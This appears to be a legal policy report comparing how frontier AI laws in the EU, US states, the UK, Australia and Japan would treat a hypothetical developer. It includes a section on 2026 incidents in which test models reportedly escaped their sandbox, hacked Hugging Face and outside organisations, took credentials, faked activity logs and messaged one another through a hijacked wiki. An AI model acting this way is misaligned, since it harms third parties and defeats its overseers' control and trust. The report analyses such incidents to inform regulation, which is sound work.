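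Neither South Korea's Act nor Canada's amended AIDA would have given the hypothetical developer anything to do during these months.

### Open-weight release

The timing of duties matters most for open-weight models, because a developer can't recall a model after releasing its weights. Ansari examined twenty methods of monitoring, verifying or controlling AI while people use it, and found that commercial technology already exists for fifteen. Most of the methods work only if the company running the model cooperates, and someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model can remove the controls inside it. The useful duties for an open-weight model are therefore those its developer has to meet before release.

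The EU, California and New York all treat a large open-weight model much like any other large model. An open licence exempts an EU developer from some paperwork, unless the model has systemic risk. Before publishing the weights of its large model, the hypothetical developer would have to evaluate the model for the EU and publish a transparency report for California. South Korea has no separate rule for open-weight models, so its three conditions for frontier systems would apply. Under the amended AIDA, the developer could have argued that it had almost no duties because a bare file of parameters was not a system.

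The small open-weight model is large enough to count as a general-purpose model in the EU, but it falls below every compute threshold for safety duties, and further training is unlikely to change that. SB 53 counts the compute used for fine-tuning as well as the original training, but someone would still have to add about 9.5×10^25 FLOP, twenty times the original training compute, to reach California's threshold. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model takes on a developer's duties if it uses more than a third of the original compute, or 1.6×10^24 FLOP here, but fine-tuning the model for hacking could take far less.

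### Developers abroad

The EU Act applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. A developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative there, unless its model is open-source and has no systemic risk. The AI Office is applying the Act to developers outside the EU. Arab48 reports that Chinese companies were among those that received its requests for information in August. South Korea's Act is written more broadly, covering conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users, but the ministry has barely enforced it.

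RAISE applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, which includes any assistant that New Yorkers can use. SB 53 has no such clause. This hardly matters for companies based in California, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but a Chinese developer could dispute whether California has any authority over it.

To pass this test, a law must bind the right company as well as apply in the right place. CSIS notes that SB 53 and RAISE impose duties only on developers. This makes sense for testing and security, which only the developer can do properly. But a company that rents the hypothetical agent and releases it onto other people's networks has no duties under either law. AIDA's amendments would have required that company to stop the agent after serious harm.

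### Research, defence and national security

All of these laws exempt some state uses of AI. The EU Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion covers systems but not models, so a developer that sells the same model to an army and to the public still has its duties for the model. South Korea's exemption also applies only where defence or security is the sole purpose. AIDA's exemption was wider because it depended on who controlled the AI, not on its purpose.

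California's SB 53 excludes lawful activity by the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk, so a developer doesn't have to plan for what an intelligence agency might lawfully do with its model.

For frontier developers, the research exemptions probably matter more. New York's is narrow, since it protects universities doing academic research. The EU's is much harder to limit, because a company can describe almost everything it does before a sale as research, testing or development. In the summer of 2026, some pre-sale testing harmed other organisations.

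### The test incidents of summer 2026

In July, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could hack, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Without being told to, the models got out of their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that the company never intended to release, according to an earlier statement by OpenAI (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its commercial models, also took part.

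One of OpenAI's teams noticed unauthorised internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand its significance. On 20 July, investigators connected the models to the break-in, which Hugging Face had disclosed four days earlier. OpenAI announced its role the next day.

Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs, the earliest in April, in which the company's models gained access to the real systems of three outside organisations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the connection open. They had not set out to escape, and mostly mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had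 not noticed the access.

#### Prevention and reporting under the EU Act

It is disputed whether the EU Act's duties to reduce systemic risks and secure models cover a model under test. Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, reports that lawyers think the research exemption covers testing. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official is quoted as replying that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing. But the official said the Act does apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

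That reply is hard to reconcile with the text. A model reaches the market when its developer supplies it to others, and a developer doesn't supply a model that escapes. The official's reading would also mean that the duty to contain a model begins only after it has escaped.

The Commission has a better argument about GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI was already selling it in Europe, the exemption for testing before sale no longer applied, so OpenAI had to manage its risks during internal tests too. The same reasoning would apply to any of the Anthropic models that were on the EU market when they were tested, but not to the research prototype.

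The Code of Practice gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. If the rule applied, OpenAI had until 25 July, and Anthropic, which identified its incidents on 24 July, had until 29 July. Virkkunen says both companies filed incident reports, but she adds in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the Commission learned of some cases from the press and that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

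A separate case shows that a reporting deadline can achieve little when nobody is monitoring for incidents. OpenAI's agents spent two months using an abandoned German wiki to pass messages to one another, and left about 18,000 posts. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, outside researchers discovered this, not OpenAI or the AI Office. OpenAI filed a report, but the Commission won't say when. Nobody has demonstrated measurable harm, so it's unclear which of the Code's deadlines applied, if any.

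The AI Office has so far responded with questions. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the inquiry as an investigation of both companies. Constantin, citing Euronews, adds that the companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Proceedings on that basis would test whether the duty to assess risks extends to research, and a court may eventually have to decide.

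#### California's definition of an incident

California's SB 53 applies to unreleased models, so the timing of the tests did not put them outside the law. The difficulty is the definition of a "critical safety incident." Under the state code, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, a developer must report such an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

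*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applies that definition, which RAISE and an Illinois law share. Three of its four categories require actual harm, at least bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. The fourth covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. The paper concludes that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

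KQED goes further and says the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, which seems too strong. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not to see whether its models would deceive the company, so the exclusion may not apply.

The case for a duty to report has also become stronger since July, when it was unclear whether the models had hidden anything. According to Mission Local, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later found in an independent report that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like deception. The requirement of increased catastrophic risk is still the hardest to meet, because a break-in at one company falls far short of 50 deaths. But OpenAI has since called the incident a "warning shot" about loss of control, so it would be awkward for the company to argue that the risk was unchanged.

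Anthropic's incidents fit the definition less well. Its models acted on the assumption, mostly wrong, that they were following the rules of an exercise, so it is hard to say they deceived their developer. Yet they took credentials from outside organisations and, in the worst case, reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Whether an incident must be reported under SB 53 can thus depend on the model's apparent motives, even when the damage to the victim is much the same.

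New York's legislators had a better definition of a reportable incident but replaced it. The earlier text of RAISE, as San Francisco Public Press describes it, would have required developers to report incidents that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, including a model's "escape" or its acting without a user's request. The Hugging Face break-in would probably have qualified. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, also believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in. OpenAI's leaders opposed that bill, and Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. OpenAI now wants California to toughen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

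#### Other laws and the companies' own responses

South Korea's frontier clause requires providers to monitor and respond to safety accidents, but it would not have applied here, because the tests were internal and the ministry maintains that no model meets the clause's conditions. AIDA's amended text would have required deployers to stop a system after serious harm. That duty might have applied to a company using the model commercially in Canada, but not to an American company testing a prototype in the United States.

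The companies responded before any regulator made them. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious runs. OpenAI paused some of its training, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused some internal work on Astra, a later model that the company thought might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. None of the five laws clearly required any of these pauses. But SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so a company that had promised such a pause could be in breach if it carried on.

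Ordinary law applied to the break-ins, but imperfectly. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had done the same thing deliberately, it would probably have violated the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. That law generally requires somebody to gain access intentionally, and OpenAI says no person did. Victims could sue for negligence, but they would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Data-breach laws often require the hacked company to notify people whose information it has lost. The developer whose model did the hacking may have no such duty, although it knows far more about how the attack happened.

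### Whether duties should begin before release

The simplest argument for earlier duties is that the harm came before release. Arnold and Llerena expect this to happen again because developers are usually the first to use their most capable models and sometimes run them with fewer safeguards. If AI speeds up their research, the gap between their internal models and the models they sell could also grow. Kwon and Casper gave similar reasons for worrying about internal deployment, and the summer's events support their concern.

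OpenAI already had software that read its models' written reasoning and flagged dangerous behaviour, but it had not switched this on for the tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. A duty to monitor risky tests would therefore have cost a frontier developer fairly little compared with what it spends on training.

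Reporting rules also depend on monitoring. California's 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers an incident, so it never begins for a company that doesn't check its records. Anthropic's earliest incidents went undetected from April until late July, and the company found them because it chose to look.

**Burdens on research.** Safety research sometimes needs conditions that would be unacceptable in a product. OpenAI found that a model could be more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when it ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. A law that required these protections during every test would make the tests safer but would hide the abilities they were supposed to measure. This is a good argument against applying product rules to a laboratory, though the law could still reasonably require the laboratory to keep the model contained.

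A badly written duty could also discourage testing. Arnold and Llerena note that if a company has to report only what its risk assessments find, and the law sets no minimum standard for those assessments, the company has a reason to do fewer of them or do them badly. They recommend minimum requirements, regular reports instead of a rush before each release, and the option to combine several companies' incidents anonymously. During an emergency, a company could send a short notice and give details later. These changes would remove much of the burden, and a high compute threshold would spare most universities and small companies the rest.

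A report on an unreleased model can reveal trade secrets about what a company is building, and a report on the model's weaknesses could help a thief. SB 53 therefore limits access to internal-use reports to officials with a specific need to know. Arnold and Llerena think some state laws restrict sharing too much, because a state office can do little with a national security warning it can't pass on. The EU's more flexible rule lets the Commission share confidential information with countries that have signed suitable agreements.

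Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors examine the whole company, including models that it uses only internally. Auditors could inspect the most sensitive material on site under a non-disclosure agreement, as financial auditors and security testers already do. This seems a reasonable answer to the worry about secrecy, but auditors can't yet rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues say that only the highest of their four levels of audit could do so, and that the top two levels aren't feasible yet.

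**Enforcement against companies abroad.** The AI Office can inspect premises only inside the EU, and a Korean or Canadian regulator is even less likely to see a test in San Francisco. Foreign governments can threaten fines or close their markets, but this works only against companies that want to sell there. Bloomberg warns that formal EU proceedings could increase tension with the United States.

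The government where the developer works is therefore best placed to enforce duties before release. For OpenAI and Anthropic, that means California or Washington. Other countries could, without policing foreign laboratories, require developers to provide a record of serious incidents during training and internal use as a condition of sale. The hypothetical developer would then have to explain its three months of internal use before it sold any access abroad, and it would risk losing its right to sell the model if it answered falsely.

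## Testing the claim that existing laws are enough: the United Kingdom, Australia and Japan

The United Kingdom has no law on frontier AI, so it could not make a developer hand over a record of incidents before a sale. Since 2023, Conservative and Labour governments have relied mainly on existing regulators and general law. Australia proposed binding rules for general-purpose models but then dropped them. Japan passed an AI law with no penalties.

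### The British case for existing law

The approach dates from a white paper that the Conservative government published in March 2023. Each regulator writes rules for how its own sector uses AI, under the laws it already enforces, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*. The main advantage is that existing regulators know their sectors. A medicines regulator already understands diagnosis and a financial regulator already understands lending, while a new AI regulator would have to learn both. *AI & Human Rights*, a law firm's commentary (Ludlam, Beard and O’Connor, 2026), warns that a single regulator could treat health care and legal services alike.

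Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, defended the approach on 25 February 2026 while answering questions from MPs and peers on the Joint Committee on Human Rights (transcript in *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). He argued that a company has the same legal responsibilities whether it uses AI or an older statistical method. He said that data protection, equality and online safety law already apply, and that anyone who suffers a loss can sue.

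Narayan also thought that governments regulate better when they can name a particular harm. He gave the example of chatbots. Ministers had found that some might fall outside the Online Safety Act, so they asked Parliament for the power to bring them under it.

The last part of the defence is the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023 that tests models before release, with their developers' agreement. Narayan said its access to unreleased models was "unparalleled globally" and that he had seen no reason to change its legal design. AISI is well funded by international standards. *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report published by WSOC-TV, puts the budget of its American counterpart at about $10 million a year, an eighth of AISI's. There is also a reasonable argument for keeping the arrangement informal, since a company may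 show more to a technical partner than to an inspector who can fine it.

Other witnesses gave the government some support. In Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*, a Microsoft executive calls the British approach "a sensible start" and a Meta executive calls it "a global model" in some respects. Stricter rules would cost both companies money, so the regulators' evidence deserves more weight. Several regulators told the committee that their main problem was a lack of resources, not powers. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, did not think AI's challenges to privacy were "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*.

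The defence works fairly well for the uses that legislators usually list. A British employer that uses an AI agent to discriminate against job applicants is breaking equality law today, whereas the EU's special duties for hiring software don't start until December 2027. But the law has to be enforced, and Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, told the committee that Britain had no regulator for many important settings, including recruitment. Computer Weekly quotes him as saying that the country regulates AI "only incidentally and not well".

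### The minister's answers on prior approval and gaps

Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, asked Narayan which regulators could block an AI system if they found serious risks before deployment. He named one example, the conditions that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 sets for automated decisions about people. He said that in most other areas, regulators check compliance after release. She compared this with medicines, which need approval before release. Narayan replied that AI was more like the internet, and that the government made up for the lack of prior approval by having AISI assess models before release.

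That answer depends on AISI being able to act on what it finds. It can advise the developer and warn ministers, but it can't require a change or delay a release.

Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, asked whether anyone had completed the analysis of gaps in AI regulation that her committee's predecessor requested in 2023. Narayan said he had not seen a single review of the gaps on AI. His department looked for gaps harm by harm, and he could not say whether regulators outside it had done the same.

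This method can work when people have already been hurt and can tell ministers about it. Narayan said the testimony of bereaved parents had helped persuade the government to act quickly on chatbots. The method works badly for a model that only its developer's staff have used, because nobody outside the company has experience of it to report.

### The promised bill

In February 2024, the UK's Conservative government had already said that voluntary measures would probably be "incommensurate to the risk" and that it would consider binding requirements for the developers of the most powerful systems. That May, the science and technology committee asked it to say what would trigger legislation, such as a model's performance or training compute. The committee was also worried by reports in Politico that AISI could not get access to some models for pre-release testing, which companies had agreed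 to at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023.

Labour won the July 2024 election with a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". This promise was much narrower than Canada's AIDA or the EU AI Act and aimed directly at frontier developers. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he would legislate within a year. *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025) reports that one purpose of the legislation was to turn the voluntary testing agreements into legal duties.

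The bill never appeared. Jackson cites anonymous Labour sources who told The Guardian that ministers were delaying it to please the Trump administration. In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Some observers saw the change as a move away from caution, but Narayan later said it reflected AI's growing importance for national security. By September 2025 the government had apparently not published a consultation, according to City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy*. That December, LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* blamed "competing priorities" for the delay.

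These explanations are compatible, and anonymous sources are weak evidence for the American one. But Darren Jones, a former Labour cabinet minister, said in September 2026 that the government would want to stay in step with the United States partly because AISI had special access to American models.

A new parliamentary session began in May 2026 without an AI bill. On 4 June the House of Lords debated whether the UK needs an AI law covering all sectors, and Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative, said it does (Hansard, 2026). Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July, promoted Narayan to a post that involves attending cabinet but did not revive the bill.

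### The human rights committee's report

The Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on 14 September 2026, after ten hearings and more than 70 written submissions. The report concludes that the law is "patchy and confused" and places duties on the wrong companies. Most duties begin at deployment, so they fall on the deployer, which often has little power to find or fix a fault in the model. Developers can then use their contracts to pass even more of the liability to deployers.

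Much of the committee's evidence concerns the limits of particular laws, which Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* summarises:

- The Equality Act applies to those who provide services to the public but not to dealings between businesses, so it may not cover a developer that sells only to other companies.
- The Human Rights Act binds public authorities, while private companies do nearly all AI development.
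- Strict liability for defective products, under which a victim need not prove that the producer was careless, applies to AI only when it is part of a physical product.
- Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act, said that misinformation and discriminatory content were outside its remit unless they were criminal.

These limits answer Narayan's argument that general law already applies. It does, but often to somebody other than the developer.

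The second main finding of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, set out in its press release *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, was that regulators lacked the power to test AI systems before release or to stop the release of one with unacceptable risks. This is slightly too strong, since the medicines regulator can keep an unapproved medical device off the market and the ICO can order a company to stop using personal data unlawfully. But no British regulator can stop a general-purpose model on the grounds that it is good at breaking into computers.

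This also explains how the regulators could say that resources were their main problem. The ICO may well have all the powers it needs to protect privacy, but nobody has the job of deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. More money for the ICO wouldn't change that.

The committee wants an AI Act that covers the whole life of a system, with heavier duties for higher risks, prior approval for high-risk systems and bans on some practices, such as subliminal techniques. It also lists the development of very powerful systems, such as superintelligence, as something that could be banned. A new independent body would investigate companies, penalise them and keep a public record of incidents. The committee's chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, had separately introduced a private member's bill to ban superintelligence, so he was not neutral on that question. But the committee included members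 of both Houses and several parties, and most of the report's findings concern discrimination, privacy and redress.

Its focus on human rights also limits how well it covers frontier AI. A classification built around discrimination and privacy could fail to cover a model that finds software flaws, and Brazil's classification might have the same gap. Requiring prior approval for models as well as uses would reduce this risk, but the committee left much of the detail to consultation and codes of practice.

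A government spokesperson responded in September that AISI was the best-resourced institute of its kind in the world and was helping to develop standards and safeguards, according to MyJoyOnline's *UK lawmakers demand new law to address AI threat to human rights*. The spokesperson did not address the finding that AISI has no legal powers. The full government response was due by 14 November, but on 17 November Ludlam and colleagues still described it as expected.

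### The business committee's ten gaps

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee examined frontier AI more directly. On 13 October it heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally from AISI and government officials, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The committee published its report on 18 November. Seven of its eleven members belong to the governing party, so ministers can't easily dismiss the report as opposition politics.

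The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) calculates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, but says this won't happen unless people and businesses trust AI. It then lists ten gaps in British safeguards.

| Gap | What is missing |
|---|---|
| 1. Harms and acceptable risks | An official decision on which harms are unacceptable and how much risk is too much |
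| 2. Access to models | A legal right for the authorities to examine a model |
| 3. Independent verification | Outside checks on what developers say about safety |
| 4. Training, internal deployment and containment | Rules for models that the public can't yet use |
| 5. Evidence before release | A compulsory safety assessment that somebody independent examines |
| 6. Incident reporting | A duty to report accidents and near misses |
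| 7. Power to stop | An authority that can halt unsafe development or deployment |
| 8. Irreversible release | Special safeguards for models that nobody can recall |
| 9. Liability and redress | Clear responsibility and a practical way for victims to get compensation |
| 10. Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who report dangers |

**Access and verification.** The committee praises AISI but says it "is not a regulator". Voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, hear about an incident or get its way when it disagrees with a company about safety. In September, for example, Mondaq reported that Anthropic had decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to AISI for testing before release. Seven months earlier, Narayan had given AISI's access as a reason not to change the institute's status.

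A right of access would not fully solve this. Mondaq reports fears that the decision was part of a strategy to keep new models under American control. If the US government told a company not to share a model, a British statute could not force the company to share it, but it could make testing a condition of selling the model in Britain.

Verification matters because companies currently judge their own models. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that developers told MPs they would not release unsafe models, but that companies have different thresholds for what counts as unsafe and each decides whether its own model meets them. Former employees described commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial reasons to stay silent. They had left over safety concerns, so they may not be typical, but their evidence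 suggests that outsiders shouldn't rely on staff to raise the alarm.

**Internal deployment and containment.** The committee wants safeguards to apply while a company is developing a system. Under its proposal, a regulator could pause high-risk training and testing. None of the laws described so far clearly gives anyone that power, a gap that the summer's test incidents showed.

Britain could use such a power because a large part of the team behind Google's Gemini models works at Google DeepMind in London, as Narayan mentioned in February. British inspectors could visit some frontier development in person, whereas Canada would have to regulate most of it from another country.

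The committee proposes an AI Safety and Security Bill and a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could delay or prohibit deployment and suspend a service whose risks nobody can control. Ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the ministers' decision. This division of work seems sensible because AISI could keep its cooperative relationship with developers while ministers made the political decision about risk.

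The regulator could not use this power with confidence until ministers had decided what level of cyber capability was unacceptable. Without that decision, a developer could argue in court that a stop order was arbitrary. The committee's proposed duties would fall on developers of "designated" high-risk systems, so coverage would also depend on who designates a system, by what criteria and how early.

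**Irreversible release** is the gap that British law can do least about. The committee says that Chinese developers are producing more and more open-weight models, which are cheap, easy to adopt and hard to control after release. A British regulator could require a London company to provide safety evidence before publishing a model's weights, but it could not stop a company in Hangzhou from publishing its own, which British users could download within minutes. The committee therefore also wants an international convention, but says that negotiations must not delay safeguards at home.

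The timetable may delay the new powers anyway. The committee asked for a bill in the next parliamentary session, which Mondaq does not expect to open before late 2027. Parliament would then have to pass the bill and the government would have to set up the regulator, so the powers might not exist before 2029. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are simpler, and it is hard to see why they should wait so long.

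### The Burnham government's position

Burnham now accepts much of what the critics say about the danger. On 30 November he told the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of other parliamentary committees, that AI was at a "tipping point". In LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, he reads from a letter in which AISI says, with high uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The tone had changed a great deal since February, when Narayan welcomed a shift in international talks away from "very long-term questions" and towards the harms people were already experiencing.

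The prime minister also said that AI tools had enabled a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. Public bodies and companies had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

His remedy is mostly international. Britain will lead the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

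- humans can control AI and step in when it goes wrong;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third resemble gaps that the business committee wants to close by law, but Burnham is asking companies to cooperate. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the government's account of his evidence, offers developers AISI's help with independent evaluation and announces a cabinet committee on AI, but it does not mention an AI bill.

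It does promise to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would set stricter security rules for providers of health care, power, water and other essential services, as well as for data centres and companies that run IT for others. An organisation that suffered a serious attack would have to report it within 24 hours. These duties are useful, but they mainly protect the targets of an attack. They would help a power company prepare for a hostile AI agent without requiring the agent's developer to test it.

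Burnham is cautious mainly because he wants to balance safety against growth and good relations with the United States. In Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*, he describes a "sweet spot" between being a "doom monger" and embracing AI without more guardrails, and says he wants to assure President Trump that Britain will take that approach. In September, more than 20 countries supported a Finnish-led declaration calling for mandatory testing before release, but Britain had not signed it. The government also rejected an emergency "kill switch", which, according to Mondaq, could work only with international agreement.

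This argument has some merit, because most frontier developers are American. But Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, so a British government that waits for an agreement may wait a long time. On the day Burnham gave evidence, Anthropic's chief executive said the company was delaying the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety, a delay that no British authority could have ordered.

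### Which British regulator could act against the hypothetical model

British law gives somebody a role at most stages of the hypothetical case, but hardly ever before the model is available.

| Stage | Who could act | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use in the United States | AISI could ask to test the model | The developer can refuse |
| Sale of the assistant | The ICO, and in some cases Ofcom | They enforce rules on personal data and online content |
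| A British employer ranks applicants with the agent | The ICO, the equality regulator and employment tribunals | Most of the liability falls on the employer |
| A customer looks for weaknesses in a power company's software | Police and prosecutors | They usually act after a crime |
| Release of the small model | Nobody beforehand | Prosecution afterwards would be difficult |

Moving the internal work to London would change little. The ICO could ask about personal data in the training set. The broadest duty that might apply is in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires employers to protect outsiders from risks to their health and safety, as far as is reasonably practicable. Inspectors can prohibit an activity that could cause serious injury. A bold inspector might use this power to stop a test that endangered a hospital, but it probably wouldn't cover a model that stole data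 without hurting anyone.

Once the assistant is on sale, the ICO has the strongest powers. Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline in 2023, and British data protection law comes from the same EU regulation, so the ICO could conceivably issue a similar order, though only over personal data. Ofcom could act if the assistant searched the live web or let users share content with one another, and the powers Narayan described were meant to cover other chatbots too. But a developer could satisfy both regulators and still sell an assistant that is very good at hacking.

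In finance, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority can investigate suppliers themselves, including AI companies, once the government designates them as critical to the financial system. If enough banks depended on the hypothetical agent, its developer might qualify. However, CoinGeek's *UK's AI approach in finance risks harm to consumers and systems* reports that the government had designated no companies by January 2026, more than a year after the scheme began, so the regulators could not yet use this power.

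The customer who examines the power company's software commits a crime under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 if the agent enters a system without permission. The Act also makes it an offence to supply an "article" while believing that somebody is likely to use it for such a crime, and it defines articles to include data in electronic form. A file of model parameters might count, which would make the Act better suited to open-weight models than Canada's AIDA was. But prosecutors would have to prove what the developer believed. A developer that had carefully tested its model for hacking and published it anyway would therefore be easier to convict than one that had never tested and could deny holding that belief.

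### Australia: guardrails proposed, then dropped

Australia came closer to binding rules than Britain did. In September 2024 its industry department published a paper proposing ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, including risk management, testing, human oversight, record-keeping and compliance checks. Whether a system counted as high-risk would depend on its foreseeable uses, but advanced general-purpose models would also count because nobody could foresee all their uses.

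The department had not settled which models to include. It asked the public whether the guardrails should apply to all general-purpose models, and whether to identify dangerous ones by training compute, expert advice or something else. It also offered three ways to legislate: change existing laws one by one, pass a framework law that would amend them together, or pass a single AI Act.

In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended pausing the guardrails until the government had finished reviewing the gaps in existing law. It thought AI-specific rules should be a last resort. The National AI Plan of December 2025 left the guardrails out. The government argued that Australia's existing laws were largely technology-neutral, that sector regulators were best placed to handle harms in their own fields, and that it could respond to new gaps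 as they appeared. It also wanted to attract investment and encourage businesses to use AI.

The Commission's advice to look for gaps first was reasonable, and Britain's science and technology committee had asked for much the same. But the 2024 paper had already identified one gap, which was that nobody could list a general-purpose model's uses in advance. A review organised by sector could easily miss it again, since each regulator would look at its own sector's uses.

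Under the plan, Australia relies on an AI Safety Institute with A$29.9 million in funding to test models, monitor risks and advise regulators. The institute, like its British counterpart, has no power to demand a model or stop a release. The 2024 proposal might have required the hypothetical developer to test both models, depending on the definition. The current approach does not require it to test either model, although Australian privacy, consumer and criminal law would apply to particular uses once the models were available.

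### Japan: a law to promote AI

Japan's parliament passed the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of AI-related Technology in May 2025, and the Act took full effect that September. It defines AI broadly, as technology that imitates human abilities such as reasoning and judgement, together with systems that use such technology. This definition clearly covers frontier models, and the Act applies to research and development as well as use. Its scope on paper is therefore wider than that of most laws that impose real duties.

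The duties are very light. Companies that develop or use AI must cooperate with government measures, but they face no penalty if they don't. The government can study trends in AI at home and abroad, investigate cases in which misuse has violated people's rights, and give companies guidance and advice. A strategy headquarters led by the prime minister draws up a national plan, which the cabinet first approved in December 2025.

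The government's reasons were that Japan had fallen behind other countries in developing and using AI, and that many Japanese people were uneasy about the technology. It wanted to both promote innovation and manage risks, using criminal law and sector laws to deal with actual harm and voluntary guidelines to cover the rest. Japan's AI Safety Institute, founded in 2024, publishes guidance on evaluating models but does not license them.

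This approach can adapt quickly. Japanese companies often follow official guidance even when the law doesn't require it, but a foreign developer with no office in Japan has less reason to. If the hypothetical developer sold its agent there, officials could ask how it had tested the agent for cyberattacks and advise it to do more. If the developer ignored them, they couldn't use the Act to keep the agent off the Japanese market.

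## Bills written for frontier systems: proposals in Britain and the United States

No British, Australian or Japanese law requires developers to test a frontier model before release, but some legislators want to go much further than testing. On 8 September 2026 Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, introduced a bill that would make it a crime to build superintelligence in Britain. Members of the US Congress introduced a similar bill two weeks later. Both bills apply according to what a system can do, so a developer couldn't avoid them by not stating a purpose for its model. Enforcing them would require someone to decide whether a particular model has the prohibited abilities.

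### The British definition

The campaign group ControlAI wrote the British bill with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. ControlAI's draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence as an AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police in their work. Mondaq (2026) quotes almost the same words from the bill as introduced, though other details of the draft may have changed.

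Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* describes this as a definition by outcomes. A clear advantage is that nobody has to compare a machine's intelligence with a person's. The definition would ban a system that could disable the police, but could allow a much more impressive one that is brilliant at mathematics.

The definition is ambiguous because its verbs differ so much in strength. Displacing the government means a coup, while circumventing the police could describe an ordinary burglary. The requirement of serious damage to national security rules out burglary, but perhaps not a hacking agent that can shut down the power grid without being traced. The system also doesn't have to act on its own, so a model that showed a hostile state how to disable British air defences might qualify. On a narrow reading, the ban covers only a machine that could seize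 power, but on a broad one it might cover a model as good at finding software flaws as Anthropic's Mythos.

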